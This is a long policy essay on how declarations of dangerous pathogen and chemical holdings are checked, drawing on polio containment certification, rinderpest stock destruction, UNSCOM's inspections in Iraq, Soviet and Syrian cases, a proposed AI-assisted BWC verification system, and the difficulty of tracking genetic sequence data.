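### Certifying the facilities that keep polio

A facility that wants to keep the virus goes through up to three stages. It first receives a certificate of participation, which commits it to the process. If an audit finds that some faults remain, the facility receives an interim certificate. It receives a full certificate of containment when it meets the standard. National authorities carry out the audits, and a global commission reviews the results before a certificate becomes valid.

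The number of poliovirus facilities has fallen from 102 in 30 countries in 2018 to 71 in 21 countries in October 2025. GPEI's *Country progress towards poliovirus containment certification* (2026) lists 70 in 20 countries on 3 August 2026. Only ten of these had full certificates, up from three in November 2025. The deadline for certifying all 70 is the end of 2026 and will almost certainly be missed.

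The numbers of facilities at each stage in this short list add up to 72, two more than the sum of the country totals, because the entries for France and Japan each contain one more than the country's total. This is probably a clerical error, perhaps from counting a facility under both its old and new certificates. Even so, it occurred in a table that officials compiled from 20 countries' returns about buildings, which are far easier to count than vials.

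Some countries have hardly started. In November 2025 the commission expressed "deep concern" that none of China's seven facilities had even the first certificate, and that Romania had no authority to oversee its one facility. It also complained of a lack of information about the United States, which has 22 facilities, more than any other country. Less than two weeks later Ottendorfer and colleagues, who work for or with the American authority, published their detailed account. It may make the programme more transparent, but most of its figures end in 2024, and the commission needs current information to check a programme.

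The American audits show how difficult the standard is to meet. In early assessments of seven facilities, auditors found faults in 27 of the 39 inventory requirements they checked, or 69 per cent. At the final audits of three facilities, they found faults in 20 per cent. Those three were among the most committed laboratories in the country, since others had by then given up their stocks and one had stopped responding after the authority endorsed its first certificate.

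American laboratories take part by agreement because no US law requires them to meet the polio standard, whereas smallpox virus is regulated by law as a select agent. According to *Navigating change*, an article on the American programme, the survey and the oversight of facilities now continue independently of WHO. The United States also helped set up a group of national authorities that works on common policies outside WHO. This may keep standards similar, but it is unclear how the global commission would verify American facilities if the US authority no longer sends it applications.

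### Rinderpest and the register of holders

Epidemiologists who surveyed about 150 countries after rinderpest was declared eradicated in 2011 found that 44 laboratories in 35 countries still held samples or vaccine strains of the virus. Many were veterinary laboratories that had diagnosed the disease or made vaccine against it and had never discarded the material.

FAO and WOAH asked countries to destroy their rinderpest stocks or send them to approved holding facilities. They keep a register of these facilities in two categories, one for storing the virus itself and the other for storing vaccine and the material to make it. Approved facilities include laboratories in Ethiopia, Japan and the United States. Experts inspect a facility before it joins the register. The two organisations must also approve any research with the virus.

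Each country's veterinary authority must also report every year on any rinderpest material that remains in the country, including material outside the approved facilities. The reports cover only material that governments know about, but officials could compare them with the register of facilities allowed to hold the virus and approach any other holders. FAO and WOAH could offer help with destroying or moving the material, which made it easier for laboratories with little money to admit having it.

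The largest known collection of rinderpest virus belonged to the Pirbright Institute in England, which had received samples from many countries as the world reference laboratory for the disease. Its scientists sequenced the full genome of each distinct strain before destroying the virus, an approach that became known as "sequence and destroy". In June 2019 the institute announced that it had destroyed its archive of about 3,000 vials.

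### What the institute gave up

Once a virus has been sequenced, scientists don't need the stored sample to trace how strains were related, design diagnostic tests or compare any virus that turns up later with the old collection. If rinderpest reappeared, they could judge from the sequence whether it had escaped from a known stock.

A genome sequence does not preserve everything in a virus sample. A sample usually contains many slightly different copies of the virus, and a published genome is normally a consensus that records the most common letter at each position, so rare variants may be lost. Once the sample is destroyed, nobody can check the sequence against it for errors. Scientists also cannot reliably predict from the sequence how severe a disease a strain would have caused in cattle or how quickly it would have spread.

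Smallpox research gives a small example of this limit. CDC had identified ten versions of the protein that one antiviral drug targets. It had viruses with seven of them, so it could show directly that the drug worked against those. For the other three, it had to plan indirect tests with a related virus. These tests may well be good enough, and WHO's committee encourages them because they reduce work with live smallpox virus, but they rest on more assumptions than direct tests.

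A sequence may also be enough to bring a virus back. The committee noted in 2021 that scientists in one country had rebuilt the virus that causes COVID-19 from its published genome before that country had reported any cases. This complicates the case for "sequence and destroy", because destroying a virus removes less of the danger when its sequence is a good substitute, but loses more knowledge when the sequence is a poor one.

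Destroying the vials and keeping the sequences still seems a good exchange in practice. A vial can leak or infect someone by accident, and a thief could use it almost immediately, while rebuilding a virus from its sequence takes a skilled team and a suitable laboratory. Pirbright eliminated the risks from its vials, and the risk of someone rebuilding the virus stayed roughly the same for strains whose genomes were already public. Publishing the genomes of strains that nobody had sequenced before created a new risk, though probably a small one. Keeping those few genomes in a restricted archive would have reduced it, but would have made them harder for other researchers to use.

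The institute certainly gave up the ability to count copies. Officials can visit Pirbright and confirm that a freezer is empty, but they cannot confirm how many copies of a genome exist or who has them. WOAH's rules reflect this boundary by treating a full-length physical copy of the rinderpest genome as rinderpest material, but not the same genome stored as text.

The smallpox repositories have done the sequencing without the destruction. In late 2021 VECTOR still had 88 isolates to sequence and CDC had 15, and the committee wanted the data for all available isolates made public. Completing this work would remove one reason for keeping the virus, but research that needs live virus would remain. (Separate WHO rules limit who may hold smallpox DNA.)

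### Who declares and who checks

| | Smallpox | Polio | Rinderpest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares | The two repositories, to WHO's committee | Laboratories, to a national authority that reports to WHO | National veterinary authorities, to WOAH every year |
| Who checks | International inspectors, in principle every two years | National auditors, with review by a global commission | Experts sent by FAO and WOAH, at approved facilities |
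| What remains unknown | Forgotten or hidden samples anywhere else | Untested samples, laboratories that never answered, and conditions at many uncertified facilities | Forgotten or mislabelled samples, and stocks that governments don't know about |

Of the three viruses, smallpox is held at the fewest sites and has the strongest checks. Polio has the most holders, and its auditors come from the same country as the laboratories they audit. The American auditing authority is part of CDC, which has its own polio laboratory, so the authority hired an outside lead auditor for that laboratory. Rinderpest falls between the two. Its approved facilities face international scrutiny, but a government that reports having no virus will not normally be visited.

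In all three systems, inspectors visit only the laboratories that report having the virus, so a laboratory that reports nothing avoids an audit. For polio, reporting takes considerably more effort than not reporting. American facilities waited an average of 19 months between applying for an interim certificate and receiving it. This burden pushes some laboratories to destroy stocks they don't need, as WHO wants, but it also gives busy directors a reason not to search their freezers thoroughly.

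A "nothing held" reply would be stronger evidence if the laboratory had to state which freezers its staff had searched, when, and who had signed for each. In reply to a general question about smallpox, the person responsible for the Bethesda cold room could have honestly but mistakenly said there was none. Signing for that room would have required opening the boxes.

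## How a declaration is checked against evidence

Requiring a signature for every freezer would catch honest mistakes, but a government that meant to deceive could tell its staff to sign. To catch a lie, outsiders need evidence that the government does not control, and the kind of evidence they need depends on what the government is lying about.

Some methods are much better at testing whether a declaration is correct than whether it is complete. If a ministry declares that a factory makes only vaccines when staff there also make material for weapons, the entry is incorrect, but inspectors know where to go to test it. If the ministry leaves the factory off its list, the declaration is incomplete, and nothing on the list will lead inspectors to it.

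| Method | Use in testing correctness | Use in testing completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Random visits to declared sites | Comparing rooms, staff and records with the entry | Very little, unless documents or staff mention another site |
| Supplier and customs records | Judging whether purchases fit the declared work | Finding purchases that no declared site can explain |
| Satellite and aerial images | Noticing new buildings or changes in layout | Finding a site, though seldom its purpose |
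| Scientific papers | Comparing published research with the declared research | Finding laboratories that are not on the list |
| Insiders and defectors | Learning what a site is really for | Learning of sites and documents that outsiders have never heard of |
| Challenge inspections | Testing a specific accusation | Entering an undeclared site once someone has located it |

### What random visits can find

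A hypothetical country declares 40 sites and lies about two of them. Inspectors visit eight randomly chosen sites a year, one more than the 2001 draft protocol would have allowed in any one country.

The inspectors leave 32 of the 40 sites unvisited, so they have a 32/40 chance of missing a given false site. If they miss it, 31 of the other 39 sites are also unvisited, so they have a 31/39 chance of missing the other false site too.

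Chance of missing both = 32/40 × 31/39 ≈ 0.64

The chance of visiting at least one false site is about 36 per cent. To raise it to 90 per cent, the inspectors would have to visit 27 of the 40 sites in a single year.

Inspectors who visit a falsely declared site may not recognise that the declaration is false. If the ministry has declared 40 staff and the inspectors meet 200, they will probably notice. If the ministry has lied only about the purpose of the work, they may see nothing wrong. Suppose a visit to a false site exposes the lie half the time. The inspectors have a 32.8 per cent chance of visiting exactly one false site and a 3.6 per cent chance of visiting both, which would give them two chances to notice the lie.

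Chance of exposing a lie = (0.328 × 0.5) + (0.036 × 0.75) ≈ 0.19

The chance that a visit exposes a lie has fallen to 19 per cent. Over five years of such visits, the chance of exposing at least one lie would be about 65 per cent if each visit were independent of the others. The real figure is probably lower, because a host whose cover story worked last year has reason to expect it to work again.

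Inspectors have no chance of visiting a site that the country has not declared, even if they visit all 40 declared sites every year, unless something they find at those sites leads them to it.

### Iraq and the missing growth medium

The most thorough test of a state's biological declarations took place in Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq had to disclose these weapons, and a new inspectorate, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), had to verify the disclosure and supervise their destruction. In August 1991 the Council demanded a "full, final and complete disclosure". Iraq submitted five documents with that title on its biological programme over the next six years.

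| Disclosure | Iraq's account | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| May 1992 | A very small defensive research programme | UNSCOM continued to collect evidence against it |
| March 1995 | The same, with a staff of ten | UNSCOM saw no merit in trying to verify it |
| August 1995 | An offensive programme, but no filled weapons | Iraq withdrew it after 13 days |
| June 1996 | An offensive programme that had filled weapons | An international panel recommended rejecting it |
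| September 1997 | Essentially nothing new | Successive panels found it deficient |

The evidence against the early versions of Iraq's declaration came largely from trade. Laboratories grow bacteria in a nutrient mixture called growth medium. In April, the United Nations (1995) reported that an Iraqi state agency had imported nearly 39 tonnes of it in 1988. Iraq said the medium was for diagnostic tests in hospitals, but by its own figures they used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate, the shipment would have lasted nearly two centuries, but the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five years.

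The evidence cast doubt on Iraq's claim that its purchase of growth medium was a one-off mistake. The medium came in large drums, whereas hospitals buy small packages because an opened package soon spoils. The purchasing agency had not ordered the types that hospitals use most, and the health ministry had gone on buying its usual small amounts. Inspectors also found signs of further purchases in 1989 and 1990.

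Inspectors found about 22 tonnes of the medium still in storage, which left 17 tonnes unaccounted for. Iraq said it had sent the 17 tonnes to provincial hospitals, where rioters had destroyed the medium and the paperwork after the war. By this account, hospitals in regions without riots, such as Baghdad, had received none. Iraq produced documents to support the story and later admitted that it had "recreated" them.

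This comparison worked because growth medium, unlike bacteria, does not multiply. The inspectors could use supplier information and Iraq's own statements to add up the tonnes imported and compare the total with a plausible need, without finding a weapon or entering a secret laboratory.

Iraq described a large plant at Al Hakam as an animal feed factory, but it had costly safety features that such a factory would not need, and no foreign contractor or supplier had visited it. Iraq had also falsified the paperwork for some of the plant's equipment. In April 1995 UNSCOM told the Security Council there was a "high risk" that Iraq had used the imports to make biological agents for weapons.

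### The admissions of 1995

According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (October 1995), Iraq admitted for the first time on 1 July 1995 that it had run an offensive programme and produced biological agents at Al Hakam. It still denied having put any agents into weapons, and repeated the denial in its written disclosure of 4 August.

Three days later General Hussein Kamel, who had directed Iraq's weapons programmes for much of their history, left Baghdad and received asylum in Jordan. Iraq's leaders said he had hidden information from the UN without their knowledge. On 17 August they withdrew the latest disclosure and admitted to filling 191 bombs and missile warheads shortly before the war. UNSCOM soon recovered a large cache of documents from a farm.

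The growth medium probably did much to bring about the July admission, but Iraq also wanted the Council to lift economic sanctions and had offered to discuss the biological programme if that looked likely. Trade data had exposed Iraq's false account of its activities, but Iraq did not admit to the weapons or reveal how far the programme had gone until an insider's defection forced it to.

UNSCOM had powers that nobody has proposed giving to a BWC inspectorate. By October 1995 its biological monitoring covered 79 sites, including 35 research and university sites and 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies, because many ordinary businesses had equipment that a weapons programme could use. The biological team had made more than 150 visits since April, mostly without notice. Aircraft had flown more than 850 surveillance missions for the commission as a whole, and its operating costs were about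 to reach $100 million.

### A balance that would not close

UNSCOM's main method was the material balance, which worked well for missiles. The United Nations' *Letter Dated 27 January 1999* (1999) reports that inspectors had accounted for 817 of the 819 longer-range missiles Iraq had imported. The supplier had given the inspectors delivery data and serial numbers, and they could dig up the engines of missiles that Iraq had destroyed.

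UN inspectors declined to present a material balance for Iraq's biological weapons because there was "no firm basis for either side" of it. They could not establish how much growth medium Iraq had acquired, how much agent it had made from the medium, how much of that agent it had put into weapons, or how much it had destroyed. Uncertainty at each stage carried over into the next, and the few surviving production records could not resolve it.

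Iraq made its declarations even harder to check in 1991 by secretly destroying weapons and materials, although the Security Council had required international supervision. Iraq said that the order to destroy the biological weapons was oral, and none of its representatives could recall the exact date. Physical evidence at one site contradicted Iraq's claim that it had destroyed 15 biological warheads at the same time, so the inspectors concluded that it had kept some for longer than it said.

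The inspectors had some confidence in what Iraq had handed over for destruction, far less in what it said it had destroyed on its own, and little or none where both physical evidence and documents were lacking. They also withdrew earlier favourable findings, which had generally accepted Iraq's declarations at face value.

Iraq considered its declaration complete. In *A Factual Report about Iraq's Implementation of its obligations*, it maintained that its June 1996 disclosure took all of UNSCOM's comments into account. In August 1998 it argued that UNSCOM must either show that Iraq still had banned items or declare that it had complied. UNSCOM replied that the Security Council had placed the duty of disclosure on Iraq, and that Iraq controlled the most important information.

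UNSCOM was right about the rule, because a state could otherwise benefit from destroying its records. But the rule also meant that Iraq could not clear itself if it had destroyed both the weapons and the evidence.

American intelligence analysts cited the unresolved accounts of Iraq's stored biological weapons material in their 2002 estimate of the country's weapons, according to *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*, part of a 2004 US Senate report. They noted that Iraq might have made two to four times as much of two agents as it had admitted. British officials heard similar warnings. *Development of UK strategy and options, November 2002 to January 2003*, a chapter of Britain's later inquiry into the war, quotes an assessment that Iraq had left a significant quantity of growth medium out of its latest declaration. The omission looked deliberate because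 someone had renumbered the pages.

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. In October 2004 Charles Duelfer, who led the search for weapons, told the Senate that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles after the 1991 war, according to *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* in Arms Control Today. His team was more cautious about biological agents. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Iraq "appeared" to have destroyed its undeclared stocks, but the team could not document that the destruction was complete, and Iraq had kept some seed stocks (samples for starting new cultures).

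Iraq's declarations were false or incomplete for years, and the inspectors were right to reject them. A gap in the accounts is evidence that the accounts are bad, and it may also be evidence of a hidden stock, but in Iraq's case too many people assumed that bad accounts meant a hidden stock.

### The Soviet programme and the trilateral visits

The Soviet Union was one of the BWC's three depositary governments, but it secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a nearby military laboratory, but for more than a decade they could not prove it.

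President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had been responsible for the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson then plotted where the victims had been in the days before they fell ill. Most had been in a narrow zone that lay downwind of the military laboratory on one particular day. The team published its findings in 1994. It relied on interviews, graves, hospital lists and weather records, and did not need access to the laboratory.

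The wider programme came to light mainly through people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a network of ostensibly civilian institutes that worked on weapons. American and British experts visited four of these in January 1991, but their hosts denied that the work was offensive.

In 1992 Russia declared on a voluntary form, Form F of its confidence-building report, that an offensive programme had run from 1946 to March 1992. By its own account, the programme had continued for 17 years after the BWC took effect. But Russia denied that the Soviet Union had stockpiled biological weapons, and American and British officials considered the account incomplete.

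In their Trilateral Statement of September 1992, the United States, Britain and Russia agreed on a way to settle their doubts. Each side could visit non-military biological sites at any time, with unrestricted access, interviews and sampling. Visits to military sites would follow on a reciprocal basis. Western teams inspected several Russian civilian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited sites in the United States and Britain, including some owned by pharmaceutical companies.

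The governments never agreed on rules for the military sites, and the process had ended by the middle of the decade. Western inspectors have never entered the main Russian military biological laboratories, including the one in Yekaterinburg. Even thorough visits to the civilian sites could not establish what was happening at the military ones.

The United States has since recorded its doubts in the State Department's annual compliance reports. In the April 2025 edition, it assessed that Russia maintains an offensive programme and is violating Articles I and II of the BWC. It also complained that Russia's confidence-building reports had never satisfactorily documented what became of the Soviet programme. Russia denies the charge. The public version contains little of the underlying evidence, so other governments must either trust American intelligence or investigate for themselves.

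### Projects that the United States left out

American reports have had gaps too. On 4 September 2001, six weeks after the United States rejected the draft protocol, the *New York Times* revealed three secret projects in the American biological defence programme. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small production plant from commercial equipment and run it with harmless organisms. Another Pentagon agency planned to reproduce a genetically altered strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described.

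The United States had not described any of these projects in its confidence-building reports, although Part 2 of Form A asks for an account of the defence programme. Officials said all three were defensive and therefore legal, since the country needed to know what an enemy could do. Some arms control specialists replied that the bomblet, at least, breached the BWC or came close to doing so, because Article I separately bans equipment designed to deliver biological agents for hostile purposes.

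The government that omitted these projects publishes more about its biological defence than most. The omission does not establish a hostile purpose, but it meant that other governments could not ask about the projects before reading about them in a newspaper. Few of those governments would have accepted that explanation for such a plant in Iraq.

The episode also helps explain American resistance to visits. *International Criminal Law and Sanctions to Reinforce the BWC*, an editorial in the December 2001 issue of the *CBW Conventions Bulletin*, argues that the White House opposed verification partly because it feared exposing defence and intelligence work. The editorial sees this fear as a reason to support the protocol, because if American officials thought that even its mild visits might uncover their secrets, a government with an illegal programme would have to worry too.

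### Syria's chemical declaration

Syria's experience with the Chemical Weapons Convention shows how a binding declaration can pass one test and fail the other. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. An international mission removed them by mid-2014, and other countries helped destroy them. Inspectors could weigh and sample the declared chemicals, so this part of the declaration was relatively easy to check.

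In 2014 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) set up a team to examine gaps in Syria's chemical weapons declaration. Over the following decade, as the team compared its samples, documents and interviews with Syria's account, the government amended the declaration about 20 times, but many questions remained open. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible.

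After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new authorities promised to cooperate. OPCW teams returned in 2025 with a list of more than 100 places that might have been involved in the chemical programme, in addition to the 26 or so that Assad's government had declared. Some may turn out to be irrelevant, and others may have lost their evidence to bombing or looting.

The inspectors had a legal right to declarations, had sampling equipment, and had access to some sites for more than ten years, but the best opportunity to complete the list came when the government changed. Defectors provided similar opportunities in the Soviet and Iraqi cases. States cannot schedule such events, but an inspectorate that has kept every earlier version of a declaration can make much better use of a new witness, because it can compare the witness's statements with what the government said before.

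### What outside evidence adds

Outsiders can collect some evidence without waiting for a defector. Scientific papers usually name the authors' institutions and often describe the organism and containment level. If researchers at an institute publish work from a maximum-containment laboratory that their government has not declared, other states can ask the government why it left the laboratory out. Papers are less useful for detecting secret work, because its managers can forbid publication. A scientist who suddenly stops publishing may arouse suspicion, but may also have changed jobs.

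Analysts can also compare Form A with maps of laboratories, at least for countries that publish their reports. Global BioLabs, a project led by Filippa Lentzos and Gregory Koblentz, used public information to identify 51 maximum-containment laboratories in operation in 2023 and 18 more planned or under construction. A mismatch between the map and a declaration often has an innocent explanation. For example, a laboratory may have opened after the reporting year or still be awaiting its licence. The map also has little information on level 3 laboratories.

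Satellite images can reveal a new building, a guarded perimeter or unusual construction. They are less informative in biology than in the nuclear field, where reactors and large enrichment plants have distinctive features. A laboratory that makes vaccines and one that makes weapons can look the same from above. Images are most useful when another source has already given analysts a reason to look at a particular place.

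Trade data worked as a check on Iraq's declaration because Iraq bought far more growth medium than its stated need. In a country with a large pharmaceutical industry, 39 tonnes of growth medium might attract no attention, and a country that makes its own would leave no import record.

Even weak evidence of this kind can make visits much more effective. In the earlier example, a country declared 40 sites, two of them falsely. Suppose analysts use papers, images and purchases to pick out ten suspicious sites, including both false ones. If inspectors choose their eight visits from those ten instead of from all 40, the chance of reaching at least one false site rises from 36 to 98 per cent. If each visit to a false site exposes the false declaration only half the time, the chance of exposing at least one rises from 19 to 64 per cent.

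The gain depends on the analysts being right. If neither false site is in their group of ten, the chance of finding one drops to zero, so a sensible inspectorate would reserve a few visits for sites chosen at random. Analysts can also spot undeclared sites, which can't be found by choosing at random from a list of declared ones.

### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise because the United States had resisted verification since 2001. Russia called the idea "brilliant" (Fluegel, 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*). NTI also welcomed it, and pointed to its own use of machine learning to detect signs of nuclear proliferation.

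The United States submitted no working paper to the December 2025 BWC meetings, but it briefed several delegations and held a lunchtime event on 15 December. At the event, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said AI could help governments fill in their confidence-building reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect outbreaks early and improve the screening of DNA orders. He mentioned verification at the end but did not connect it to AI, according to *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a January 2026 post on The Trench by the analyst Jean Pascal Zanders, who attended the event.

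Zanders concluded that the "verification system" had never been a concrete plan. Fluegel, writing shortly before the event, also doubted that AI could fill the gap by itself, but considered this irrelevant. He thought the speech was a rare political opportunity that diplomats should use to win American support for practical work, including helping poorer countries with their reports. The two disagree mainly about how much a signal from Washington matters when no document follows it.

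Current AI could easily do some of the tasks on DiNanno's list. A model can read reports in six languages, compare each year's answers with the previous year's, and match declared laboratories with scientific papers and company records. The reports are now neglected, so even a modest tool would be an improvement. The obstacle is partly political, because such a tool would need the open sources that Iran does not want the Implementation Support Unit to use.

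False alarms are a harder problem. A system might screen 1,000 laboratories, two of which hide illegal work, and flag 90 per cent of the guilty and 5 per cent of the innocent. On average it would flag about two guilty laboratories and 50 innocent ones. This would greatly help inspectors decide where to go, since they would have 52 places to consider instead of 1,000. But a flag would be nearly worthless as grounds for an accusation, because about 96 per cent of the flagged laboratories would have done nothing wrong.

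Nobody could be sure of the 90 per cent figure, either. Developers would need many confirmed examples of illegal programmes to train and test the system, and there are only a few, most of them decades old. A government that knew which signs the system used could also avoid producing them.

The trust that Trump promised would be the hardest part to achieve. A state accused on the basis of an American model's output would want to see the data and the reasoning, some of which might come from intelligence that the United States would not share. At the December event, an NGO representative asked how states could ensure that AI verification works and keep confidence in it from eroding. Zanders writes that the speakers sidestepped the questions. One answer would be for the system to produce only leads, with references to documents that any government can check for itself.

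### Whether the treaty can be verified

Some specialists now believe that true verification of the BWC may be impossible. In Fluegel's summary of their reasoning, the same equipment and processes can produce a medicine or a weapon, so an observer "cannot immediately distinguish" legitimate research from a covert programme.

The weak point of this argument is the word "immediately", because one visitor probably can't tell the difference in an afternoon. UNSCOM's inspectors inferred Iraq's purpose over several years from the amount of growth medium, its packaging, the design of Al Hakam, the secrecy around it and the forged paperwork. Each fact had a possible innocent explanation, but Iraq could not find one that explained them all.

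Sceptics can answer that UNSCOM did not establish the existence of filled weapons until an Iraqi general fled, even though Iraq was a defeated country under sanctions and inspectors could go almost anywhere. No state would accept such inspections voluntarily. Biotechnology has also become cheaper and more compact since then, so a modern programme might not need to buy materials by the tonne.

The *CBW Conventions Bulletin* editorial sets a lower standard, much as Rosenberg did. A system of declarations, visits and investigations must deny governments considering a violation "confidence that their attempts at deception and coverup will not arouse suspicion". By this standard, the 19 per cent chance in the example is not a failure, since a government planning a ten-year programme would face that risk every year, along with the risks from defectors, suppliers and foreign intelligence.

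How much the risk of detection deters a government depends on what happens if it is caught. The editorial concedes that detection has little effect without sanctions, and proposes a treaty under which any member state could prosecute or extradite people who order or knowingly assist the making of biological weapons. Syria's government survived for more than seven years after investigators blamed it for the attack on Khan Shaykhun, which suggests that exposure alone may not deter a ruler with powerful allies.

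The threat of inspections did not make Iraq tell the truth, but it seems to have led Iraq to destroy most of its weapons, probably because hiding them had become a liability. If so, the inspectors achieved much of their purpose but could not confirm it, and the verification system failed mainly at providing reassurance.

The critics' best point is that a verification system can reach the wrong conclusion. A weak system can clear a guilty state, as UNSCOM's early findings partly did, and a strict one can leave an innocent state under permanent suspicion. Inspectors can reduce both dangers by reporting what they checked, what they could not check and how confident they are, instead of giving a verdict of compliance or non-compliance, but governments would still have to read those qualifications.

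The claim that biology cannot be verified is correct in the sense that no check can certify that a country has no biological weapons. It is much less convincing if the aim is to make a secret programme riskier and more expensive, which even imperfect checks can do. Experiments could help show how much riskier. The figure of one lie exposed in every two visits is invented, and few trials exist from which to estimate a real one. The editorial called in 2001 for more practice visits to defence laboratories and industrial plants. The organisers of such visits could hide a mock violation in some of the buildings without telling the inspectors, then count how often the inspectors found it.

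## Registers and tracking of genetic sequence data

UN inspectors could account for almost all of Iraq's imported missiles because each was a physical object with a serial number, but information is much harder to track. An inventory works well when each item is in one place at a time, moving it leaves a gap, making another is slow or visible, and destroying it means the holder no longer has it. Plutonium largely meets these conditions, while a file containing a genetic sequence meets none.

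| Condition | Plutonium | Pathogen sample | Sequence file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each item is in one place | Yes | Yes, for a vial | No, identical copies can exist on many computers |
| Moving it leaves a gap | Yes, if the gap exceeds the measurement error | For a whole vial, but not for a trace | No, the original stays where it was |
| Making another is slow or visible | Yes, it takes a reactor and a separation plant | No, the organism multiplies | No, copying takes seconds |
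| Destroying it ends the holding | Yes, though destroying it is difficult | For that vial, but not for cultures grown from it | Only if someone deletes every copy |

Suppose the vaccine institute sequences its bacterium and finds a genome of five million letters. As plain text, the file takes up about five megabytes, roughly the size of a phone photo. If a technician emailed it to a colleague abroad, an auditor who later opened the folder would find nothing missing. The mail server might have a record of the message, but copying the file to a memory stick would leave less evidence.

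Deleting a sequence from an archive does not ensure that every copy is gone. In 2020 the US National Institutes of Health removed some early COVID-19 sequences from its archive at the request of the Chinese researchers who had submitted them. A year later the American virologist Jesse Bloom found the files still on Google's cloud storage and used them to reconstruct parts of 13 viral genomes.

The institute still benefits from listing its sequence files, because its director then knows which files it holds and who can open each one. But the list cannot show that nobody else has copies.

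Governments have tried to track sequence data mainly to learn who profits from it, so that the countries where the organisms came from get a share. Diplomats call this benefit sharing. Although most of this work has had little to do with weapons, it is relevant to arms control because the diplomats have spent ten years on the same copying problem.

### Why the biodiversity treaty gave up on tracking

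The Convention on Biological Diversity, in force since 1993, recognises each country's rights over its plants, animals and microbes. Under its Nagoya Protocol, in effect since 2014, a company that wants a physical sample needs permission and must agree to share any benefits. If the company downloads the organism's sequence instead, it may owe nothing unless the original agreement also covered the data.

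The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity began discussing this gap in 2016. They call the data "digital sequence information" but have never agreed on what the term includes. According to *Navigating COP16's digital sequence information outcomes*, the term covers DNA and RNA sequences and might extend to proteins and other molecular data. The parties also commissioned research on whether databases could trace this information, which led to the Convention's *Combined study on digital sequence information in public and private databases* (2020).

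At a conference in Montreal in December 2022, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity recognised in *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2022) that tracking and tracing all genetic sequence data "is not practical". They gave no reasons. Because the statement covers "all" the data, it leaves open whether someone could track a small part of it.

Scientists submit millions of genetic sequences to public databases each year, and a briefing for the British parliament warned that tracking their later use would be challenging and could affect research, according to Wired-Gov's *Digital Sequence Information*. The three largest public databases, in the United States, Europe and Japan, exchange their contents and record 34 million downloads a year (Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026)), or about 93,000 a day.

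Software can easily log 93,000 downloads a day, but a company can keep a copy of an entire database on its own servers and search it privately. Even with perfect records, it might be unclear which sequences the company had used. If its scientists compare one gene with 10,000 others from 60 countries and design a product from the pattern they find, there is no obvious way to divide the credit. In addition, only 16 per cent of sequences in the three databases are labelled with a country of origin, according to a 2024 study that Asianet Newsable cites.

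The decision was also partly political. The parties agreed that any solution should not hinder research and should be consistent with open access to data. A system that required every user to sign in and report what they did with each sequence would probably have met neither condition, even if engineers could have built it.

### Payments without tracking

The parties gave up on tracking and created a fund that doesn't depend on it. They set out the rules two years later in Cali, Colombia, in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024). Companies in sectors that benefit from sequence data, such as pharmaceuticals, cosmetics and plant breeding, should pay into the fund if they exceed two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. The suggested payment is 1 per cent of profit or 0.1 per cent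 of revenue.

For example, a drug company with $100 million in assets, $200 million in sales and $10 million in profit would pay either $100,000, based on its profit, or $200,000, based on its revenue. The amount would not depend on how many sequences its scientists had used. In return, the company would receive a certificate that it had met its obligations for the year.

This works much like a declaration trigger, because officials can check a company's size and sector from its published accounts but can't observe its use of data. Use still matters, though, since a company that makes no direct or indirect use of sequence data owes nothing. Without records, the fund has little choice but to take a company's word that it makes no such use. The meaning of "indirect" is also unsettled. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, the president's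 text at the parties' 2026 conference, invited governments to submit their views on it.

The Cali Fund had received only $10,588 by 10 November 2026, all from five small companies. One estimate put its potential income at $929 million a year, even after allowing for companies that don't take part.

The absence of tracking is probably not the main reason some companies have not paid. Payment is voluntary, and the parties only invited governments to encourage it. Kreiken, an adviser to the Dutch delegation, adds in *Terugblik CGN-deelname aan VN-biodiversiteitstop (COP17)* that companies are waiting for more legal certainty and that the rates are out of proportion to actual use in some sectors. A compulsory levy on the same companies might raise a great deal of money without tracking sequences. However, companies that refuse to pay are under less pressure when nobody can show what they downloaded.

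The 2026 conference in Yerevan, Armenia, ended on 31 October. Miljö & Utveckling's *Cop17* reports that governments confirmed the suggested rates but postponed most of the difficult questions to their next conference, in 2028.

### What the pandemic agreement would record

WHO is trying to set up a system closer to tracking, for a much smaller set of organisms. Its member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but postponed its annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing (PABS). Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and sequences of pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Companies that use them would provide benefits such as vaccines and money. Countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished.

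Two proposals were under consideration in July 2026, one from the African countries and one from the European Union. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, explains that both would give each physical sample a unique, permanent identifier that would stay linked to any sequence made from it. Anyone with the identifier could then find out which country and laboratory the sample came from and how others had shared it.

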